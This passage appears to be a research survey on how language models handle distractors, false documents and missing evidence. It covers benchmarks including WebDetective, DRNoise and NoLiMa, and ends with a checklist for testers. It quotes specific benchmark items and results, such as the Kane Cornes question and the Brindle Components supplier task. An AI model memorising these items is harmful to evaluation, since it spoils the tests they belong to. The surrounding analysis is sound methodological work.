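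The models still failed many games when Fan and colleagues gave them the answer to every possible query at once, so asking good questions wasn't the main difficulty. GPT-5.4's success rate rose to 54.8%, but Gemini's fell to 70.8%. Many of Gemini's failures were formatting errors unrelated to the evidence. It broke the required answer format in 316 games, which would be about half of its failures if that count covers all 2,370 clean games.

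Fan and colleagues also asked the models which of these answers they could do without, deleted those, and tested the models again. The models discarded 62% to 83% of the evidence, and their success rates fell by 13 to 24 points. The researchers conclude that models are poor at recognising which evidence is necessary. However, a model that correctly judges each answer on its own can still delete too much. If the hidden number is 3, "it is 3" is unnecessary given "it is odd" and "it is greater than 2", and each of those is unnecessary given "it is 3", so the model would delete all three.

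The games have graded difficulty and several turns, but not graded noise, and the published results don't give success rates by turn. AR-Bench does track progress over rounds. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to test whether models can ask for information they lack. In its detective cases, the model questions five suspects about a murder, one question at a time, and names the culprit after 25 rounds. Another language model plays the suspects, some of whom are meant to mislead. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

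The researchers listed the key questions that would solve each case and checked how many the model's interviews had answered. GPT-4o had covered 51.2% of them after 25 rounds. Average coverage across the models rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Zhou and colleagues take the slowdown as a sign that models struggle to build new questions on earlier clues. But progress would slow even for a model that asked at random, because fewer clues would remain to be found. The models' questions are better evidence of this difficulty, because they were often as vague as "Did you notice anything unusual?"

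Giving Llama-3.1-70B more rounds helped it find more clues but barely improved its accuracy in the detective cases. Its coverage across AR-Bench rose by 45.8% in the first 50 rounds and 6.7% in the next 50. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date.

### Finding evidence and combining it

A model that gives a wrong verdict in a detective case may have missed a clue or misused the clues it had. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WebDetective, a benchmark that distinguishes between these two failures. To answer one of its 200 questions, an agent must identify the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. The intended route leads from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. The benchmark uses a copy of Wikipedia with names masked, so that an agent can find each page only through the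 one before it.

The question doesn't mention a brother or a stepmother. HotpotQA-style questions, by contrast, often state each step, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" A model can answer that by following those steps, without working out which facts it needs.

After each run, the researchers check whether the agent had every necessary fact, either from a page it visited or from memory. They test memory with prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". They then give the model only the useful pages it found and ask the question again. If it still fails, they classify the case as "forgetting", because the model can't combine those pages with what it remembers. If it now succeeds after failing in the original run, they classify the case as "led astray" by irrelevant material from its own search.

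| Model | Had every fact | Answered correctly | Forgetting | Led astray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 17.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 21.5% | 63.4% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 20.0% | 37.4% | 51.2% |

According to the paper's definitions, the last two columns show shares of the failures, but the published figures are consistent with shares of all the questions where the model had every fact.

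Qwen3-235B had the facts about as often as o3-Pro but gave fewer than half as many correct answers, so it mainly struggled to combine the facts. Song and colleagues stress that forgetting was more common than being misled, by about 10 points on average across all the models. But four of the five most accurate models were misled more often than they forgot, and the fifth did both equally often. The stronger models more often failed because of irrelevant pages they had collected themselves. An agent that searches for longer therefore adds distractors to its own evidence.

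The researchers also built a system that searches in several rounds and checks each claim against its source before answering. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, it raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 25%, a gain of ten questions. The share of questions for which it found every needed fact stayed at 61.5%, so the gain, if it isn't due to chance, came from using the evidence better.

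### One false document

Agents that search the web also find pages that are wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this by having an agent attempt each of 100 tasks twice. The question, the truthful records and the search tool stay the same, but the second version adds one false document to the collection.

In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record names the supplier, so the agent has to either match certificates with delivery times or follow a second set of records based on payments and gate logs. Both methods lead to Brindle Components. The false document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

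| Model | Correct, records only | Correct, false document added | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

One document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points for the four models that did well on the clean version. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because its accuracy on the clean version was already low.

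The records contradict the false claim, so a careful reader has grounds for rejecting it. When GPT-5.4 received all the records directly and did not have to search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. Its failures as an agent therefore came mostly from how it searched and when it stopped.

The false document reduced GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the model found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It still found at least one truthful record every time. Incomplete evidence doesn't fully explain the wrong answers, because GPT-5.4 got 81 clean tasks right while finding a complete set in only 45. It also had a complete set in 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer.

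*DRNoise* includes a simple model of why stopping matters. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes m steps, that the agent stops with probability s before each search, and that each search completes a step with probability p. With no limit on the number of searches,

probability of refuting the claim = [(1 − s)p ÷ (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

The fraction in brackets is the chance of completing a step before stopping. With three steps, a 20% chance of stopping and a 50% chance of progress, the agent refutes the claim only 30% of the time. If the chance of stopping falls to 5%, it succeeds 74% of the time. These illustrative numbers show why a larger search budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. GPT-5.4 used few of the 100 steps it was allowed.

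No experiment in *DRNoise* forces extra searches while leaving everything else alone, so it doesn't directly show whether further searching corrects the error. The nearest evidence comes from changing GPT-5.4's instructions or evidence:

| Change, with the false document present | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify what it finds | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 |
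| One set of records replaced by a report stating the true answer | 63 |
| All the records supplied directly | 91 |

A general reminder to verify left most of the errors in place. The specific instructions worked far better, but they warn the agent about the kind of document that is misleading it, which a user wouldn't know to do. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after reading records that refuted it, so more searching alone would not have fixed those errors.

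### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found simple problems on which longer reasoning reduced accuracy, even though it adds no new documents. A typical problem starts with "You have an apple and an orange", inserts one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2, and the distractors are numerical statements, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

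The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural version, they let it decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little or no reasoning and about 85 to 90% with long reasoning. With code distractors, its score fell to about 80% in the controlled version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with code distractors it improved when the model was told to reason for longer.

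The controlled version is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. In the natural version, the model chooses how long to reason, and it may reason longer because it is already confused. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell steeply only in the natural version, so confusion could explain the drop. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both versions, so the extra reasoning itself probably lowered it.

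The models' written reasoning suggests that they were distracted at first, then considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier reports of a similar pattern, in which models reach the right answer, then abandon it and reason at greater length to a wrong one.

This doesn't happen with every distractor. Gema and colleagues found no such fall on the GSM-IC arithmetic problems. They also wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that mentions the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. When told how much to reason, models, especially o3, tended to do better on these questions with more distractors. The extra distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the models were less likely to apply its usual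 solution. This is good evidence of pattern matching, because the wrong answers followed the familiar wording.

Examples in the prompt can also counteract the effect of longer reasoning. In a task where models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included other students' grades, the model kept relying mainly on study hours.

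Later results are mixed. Lee and colleagues linked longer reasoning to lower accuracy on NoisyBench, but this result comes only from the natural comparison. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models and found that the effect of longer reasoning differs between model families, which it attributes to differences in training. A search found no rerun of Gema and colleagues' problems on the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still have this weakness.

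### Revision or elimination

When a model improves after feedback, it may have revised its reasoning or only ruled out a failed answer, which even a guesser can do. But some elimination requires inference, as in AR-Bench's number game, where the model has to find a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but misplaced. Ruling out only the failed guesses would barely help, because 25 guesses cover only 0.5% of the 5,040 possibilities. A model that understands the feedback can rule out hundreds of numbers it has never tried. GPT-4o found the number 35% of the time, so it must have used the feedback to some extent. But a simple program that discards every number inconsistent with the feedback would do far better, and 61% of GPT-4o's failures involved misreading the feedback.

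Elimination of either kind only removes possibilities, but revision sometimes requires restoring one. Fan and colleagues tested this by having the game answer the model's second query falsely and correct the answer on the next turn. For example, if the hidden number is 3 and the game first replies that it is even, the model rules out 3. After the correction, the model has to restore 3 and rule out 2 and 4.

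| Model | Success, clean | Success, one reply corrected | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 57.6% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7% | 36.0% | 82% |

Every model lost more successes to the correction than to irrelevant text, so revising is harder for them than ignoring distractors. They still kept at least three quarters of their successes, which a model that could only eliminate possibilities would struggle to do. The test is fairly mild because the correction comes after one turn, before the model has done much reasoning from the false reply.

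Results are harder to interpret when a model gets a second chance to choose evidence. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) took 1,248 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4.1 Mini had answered wrongly without reading all the gold paragraphs, and let the model choose up to two more paragraphs by title. The models then answered 174 questions (13.9%) correctly, about half the 335 they answered correctly when the researchers supplied the missing gold paragraphs. Even with those paragraphs, nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

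Nobody told the models that they had failed, so this gain can't come from feedback. Some of it may be luck, because a group made up entirely of wrong answers can only improve, and some of them would probably have been correct on an identical second attempt. The experiment doesn't measure how many correct answers the same procedure would turn into wrong ones.

Repeating an attempt without feedback provides a baseline for measuring whether feedback helps. In *Forensic Paired Auditing of Multi-Hop Retrieval with Pair-ID* (2026), a system used feedback on its reading of the evidence to choose one of five follow-up actions. Its best-targeted feedback gained only 1.37 points over repeating the attempt unchanged. Two kinds of feedback led to different actions 45% of the time, but their accuracy was nearly the same (53.6% and 53.3%). A change in behaviour after feedback is therefore weak evidence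 that the revision succeeded.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) separates the effects of hints from those of evidence. Each model first answers from memory, and the researchers keep the questions it gets wrong. They vary the evidence the model receives, from none to complete, and combine each amount with either no hint or one of three differently worded hints. The passages and their order stay the same whatever the hint. If a hint helps even without evidence, the model may just be dropping its first answer and trying the next one. If it helps only when the passages support the right answer, the model is more likely to have gone back to the evidence and corrected itself.

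## Checks on whether the test measures inference

The experiments so far treat a model's score as evidence of how it reasons. That evidence is unreliable if a model can pass the test without making the intended inference, or fail even though it could make it. Some researchers have looked for both problems.

### Answering without the question

One simple check is to remove the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, gave twelve models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions about common sense. The models often beat random guessing, so the options contained clues to the right answer.

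A model that can answer correctly without seeing the question may still use the question when it is shown. To test this, the researchers built pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In their example, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is right for one of the questions. A model that looks only at the options can do no better than chance on such pairs. The researchers found 820 questions for the test by searching six existing sets for pairs in which each question's right answer matched a wrong option of the other.

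The twelve models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the original ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. A tau of 0.88 means only about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order, so no model's rank depended mainly on the options. But the comparison can't show how many points the models gained from the options, because equal gains would leave the ranking unchanged.

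A tester can do the same with an evidence pool by leaving out the question and asking which sentences belong together. In the boat puzzle, two gold sentences mention Tomas and two mention the Heron, so they form a chain that a model could spot without knowing the question. The Kestrel sentence is the only distractor that connects to this chain. Distractors that stand alone can therefore make the gold evidence easier to identify.

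### Style and memory

If people wrote the gold evidence and a language model wrote the distractors, the difference in style may also reveal the answer. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *PRGB Benchmark* by having GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max write both kinds of document. The researchers also restyled the text with several prompts and models, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 67%, which suggests that the scores don't depend on one style of writing. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier to separate gold documents from distractors without seeing the question.

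PRGB mainly measures how well models filter, combine and reason over retrieved documents. It also tries to stop them from answering from memory instead of using the documents. Testers often remove questions that models can answer without documents, but the DeR2 results showed that this doesn't always work. Choosing obscure facts is only a temporary solution, because later models may learn them.

PRGB changes the facts instead. Each item starts from a three-part fact, such as an event, the relation "host country" and the country's name. A language model writes a document with a placeholder for the country. A program then fills in different countries, and the correct answer changes to match. In the main tests, each model answers every question three times, with a different value in the document each time, and its score is the average. A model that recites the real fact will be wrong whenever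 the document gives another value.

Qwen2.5 models of several sizes answered about 30% of questions correctly with some values and incorrectly with others, so a single run per question is unreliable. Interference from memory could explain these mixed results, but so could occasional errors. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have mixed results on 27% of questions. To distinguish memory interference from occasional errors, the tester would also need to repeat the question with the same value.

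Hard distractors still lowered scores after the facts had changed. In one Chinese-language test with five distractors per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.3% when all five were about unrelated subjects and 80.8% when four were about closely related ones. The 72B model's score fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%, and prior knowledge of the answers is unlikely to explain the smaller drop.

Even with placeholders, a question can still require outside knowledge. One PRGB question is about the cost of borrowing books from Harvard, and the document gives the fees for Ivy League universities. Answering it requires knowing that Harvard is in the Ivy League.

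### Distractors built for an old shortcut

A model can also pass because the distractors target a weakness it doesn't have. AddDoc, a method from 2019, adds paragraphs that are worded like the question, and it misled earlier systems trained on HotpotQA. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) found that AddDoc did not lower the HotpotQA scores of the three language models they tested.

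They then made distractors that form a plausible chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The researchers split it into two questions: which arena it was, and how many people it seats. They changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write a paragraph to answer each altered question. In the first paragraph, GPT-4 wrote that the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, that this arena holds 4,500 people.

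These paragraphs replaced existing distractors, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same. They were also slightly shorter on average than the originals, so extra length can't explain the results. The table gives the F1 scores of the answers.

| Model | Before AddDoc | With AddDoc | Before plausible chains | With plausible chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
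| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 77.2 | 52.7 |

The two "before" scores differ because the experiments used different questions and prompts. In a smaller test with 250 questions, GPT-4's score fell by 7.2 points with two of the new paragraphs and by 14.1 with four.

Much of the harm came from paragraphs that matched the question in all but one detail, whether or not they formed a chain. When the researchers used paragraphs from different chains, which didn't connect with each other, Llama-2-70B still lost 12.8 points, compared with 15.6 for connected ones. Mixtral lost 17.0 points with unconnected paragraphs and 21.1 with connected ones, and Llama-2-13B lost 7.0 and 15.2. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs.

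The AddDoc result shows that these models did not share the older systems' tendency to be misled by similar wording, but a tester who had stopped there would have judged them much more robust than they were. When distractors don't mislead a model, the tester learns only that the model doesn't use the shortcut they target, not that it makes the intended inference. Before relying on such a result, the tester should check that the distractors mislead some system known to use that shortcut, then try distractors aimed at other shortcuts.

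Bhuiya and colleagues also removed one of the two gold paragraphs. Llama-2-13B still had an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 on a similar set of questions with both paragraphs. The model could evidently answer many supposedly two-step questions without both steps, which adding distractors would not have revealed.

All these models are now old. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones on similar distractors. With the gold documents placed first, the models answered 60% to 84% of the multi-step questions correctly. The researchers did not run the same questions without distractors, so we can't tell from these scores whether newer models lose less accuracy to distractors than the older ones did.

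### Removing the shared words

Another way to test for word matching is to remove the words that the question and the evidence share. NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching"), a 2025 benchmark, does this in long texts. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text includes the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share no keywords, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them.

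*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering task.

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary questions | 86.4 | 77.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
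| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary questions | 85.2 | 75.4 | 88% |

The tasks may differ in other ways, so word overlap may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that these models rely heavily on shared words to find evidence in a long text.

Some of the failures had causes other than poor inference. The same researchers developed a method that uses the question to adjust how a model handles word positions, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5. This adjustment is unlikely to teach the model facts such as where an opera house is, so on about a fifth of the questions the model probably knew enough but hadn't found or used the right sentence.

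NoLiMa depends on the kind of outside knowledge that PRGB is designed to exclude. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version of NoLiMa in which the model must also cite its evidence. In one variant, a second planted sentence contradicts a real-world fact. If that sentence put the opera house in Vienna, for example, a model that relied on the text would no longer link Yuki to Dresden.

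In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) removed the answer from the evidence as well. Their passages consist of hints, so a passage about Lionel Messi might describe an unnamed player from Argentina who played for Barcelona. Each question has five hints, which the researchers combined in every possible selection and order to make 325 passages. For the test set, they kept only questions that six small models had all failed to answer without any passage.

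BM25, a search method based on shared words, never ranked a useful passage first when it searched the hint passages, but it did so 45.6% of the time when it searched Wikipedia for the same questions. The best of five search methods ranked a useful hint passage first 12.9% of the time. With realistic search, the best system answered 15.3% of the questions correctly.

Mozafari and colleagues report that perfect search would raise this to 90.2%, but they count a question as solved if any one of its passages leads to the right answer. With 325 independent tries, a 1% chance of success on each would give at least one success 96% of the time. A fairer figure is about 51%, from a test in which a ranking program chose five passages from a collection of only relevant ones. Finding the evidence was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it. The models that answered the questions had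 at most 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do much better.

Adding distractors shows whether a misleading cue can draw a model away from the evidence, while removing shared words shows whether it can find the evidence without that cue. A model that uses shared words to make a shortlist, then reasons properly over it, could pass the first test and fail the second. The tester should therefore also give the model the evidence directly to see whether it can make the inference.

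### When a sound answer counts as wrong

A model that reasons well can still fail if a distractor is relevant or ambiguous, as in the dispute over NoOp. The Maineiacs question may have this problem. Teams play some playoff games at home, so a careful reader who believes both paragraphs has some reason to hesitate between the two arenas. Bhuiya and colleagues checked all 132 distractor sets that changed an ordinary word like "home" and discarded 13 because they contained contradictions.

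Yao and colleagues give a useful rule for preventing this. A distractor must differ from the gold evidence on a point that the question specifies. If the question is about the 2018 version of a standard, a document about the 2006 version is a fair distractor. In the boat puzzle, the sentence about the neighbour's brother follows the rule because the question specifies whose brother it means. "Mara's brother sails a yellow boat" breaks the rule because it differs only in the colour, which the question asks for.

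Applying the rule still requires judgement. One of their distractor types is a later repost that changes a figure from an official announcement, and a reader could reasonably trust the newer document unless the question asks for the official figure.

Their other conditions require a distractor to target evidence that the answer depends on, stay on topic, come with a record of what was changed, and contain no hint that it is artificial. Language models then check each item in four ways:

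| What the checking model sees | When the item or document fails |
|---|---|
| Question and gold documents | The model can't reach the reference answer |
| Question alone | The model already knows the answer |
| Question and one supposedly irrelevant document | The document supports the answer |
| Question and distractors | The distractors are obviously irrelevant, or nothing visible shows why they are wrong |

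The third check matters because the gold set may leave out valid evidence. Three people reviewed 100 items that had passed all four checks. They judged that 96 had valid distractors, 95 had correctly labelled irrelevant documents, and 94 were usable overall. The reviewers could see which documents were supposed to be distractors, which may have made them more likely to agree with the labels. They still judged about 6% of the items faulty, so a gap of a few points between two high scores on such a test may mean little.

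The order of the documents can also cause failures. Given the same documents, GPT-5 mini answered 79.7% of the multi-step questions correctly when the gold documents came first and 62.0% when they were in the middle. It could evidently make the inference on many of the questions it missed with the second ordering.

Strict marking can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 models sometimes lost marks because they shortened a full date to the month and year. Smaller models that copied the date word for word got full credit.

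### How people do on the same items

Testing people can show whether questions with distractors are fair, but few studies do it. Bhuiya and colleagues gave five people 49 questions with plausible distractors, and they answered 70.6% correctly on average. The researchers concluded that the distractors are not an issue for people, partly because pooling the five people's answers raised the score to 84.6%. But nobody answered the questions without the distractors, so the study can't rule out that the distractors lowered their scores. The participants also had an easier task than the models, since they saw only the relevant lines and chose from four or five options. Jia and Liang's earlier study is more informative because it tested people both with and without the added sentence.

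*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on a task with a different kind of noise. Both had to answer a question about a picture they couldn't see by questioning a vision model that often makes mistakes. Each reply came with a score for how consistently the vision model gave it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each of two vision models.

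| Type of question | People, InternVL3.5 | Best model, InternVL3.5 | People, Qwen2.5-VL | Best model, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 72.0 | 49.0 | 70.0 | 53.6 |
| Charts | 86.0 | 59.8 | 92.0 | 60.6 |
| Knowledge | 69.3 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |

People did better in every case, by 6 to 31 points. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least one person had solved, which favours people. The human scores for scenes and charts also come from 50 questions each, so a score of 72% could be off by about 12 points.

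Part of the gap may come from how people gather evidence. On two of the question sets, people started by asking for a general description of the picture 97% of the time, compared with 75% for Qwen3.5-122B and 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B usually started with a narrow question.

### A checklist for testers

The first six controls below guard against a model passing the test without inference, and the other six guard against a model failing despite making inferences. They supplement the control for text length and the word-overlap ranker.

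| Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Run the test without the question | Twelve models beat chance from the answer options alone |
| Run it without documents, and change the facts in the documents | DeR2's models answered over half the questions without any documents |
| Write gold evidence and distractors in the same way | A model could recognise distractors by their style |
| Remove one piece of gold evidence and check that the score collapses | Llama-2-13B answered many two-step questions with one paragraph missing |
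| Use distractors that target several shortcuts | AddDoc did no harm, but plausible chains did |
| Include evidence that shares no words with the question | Small models did far worse on NoLiMa than on ordinary questions |
| Run the test with the gold evidence alone | A faulty question looks like a failure to handle noise |
| Make each distractor differ on a point the question fixes | "Playoff" games may also be "home" games |
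| Check each supposedly irrelevant document for support | Reviewers found wrong labels in 5 of 100 items |
| Vary the position of the gold evidence | GPT-5 mini lost 17.7 points when it moved to the middle |
| Mark answers by meaning, and decide in advance how much detail they need | GPT-4 models lost marks for leaving the day out of a date |
| Test people on the same items with and without distractors | A human score of 70.6% means little without a clean score to compare it with |
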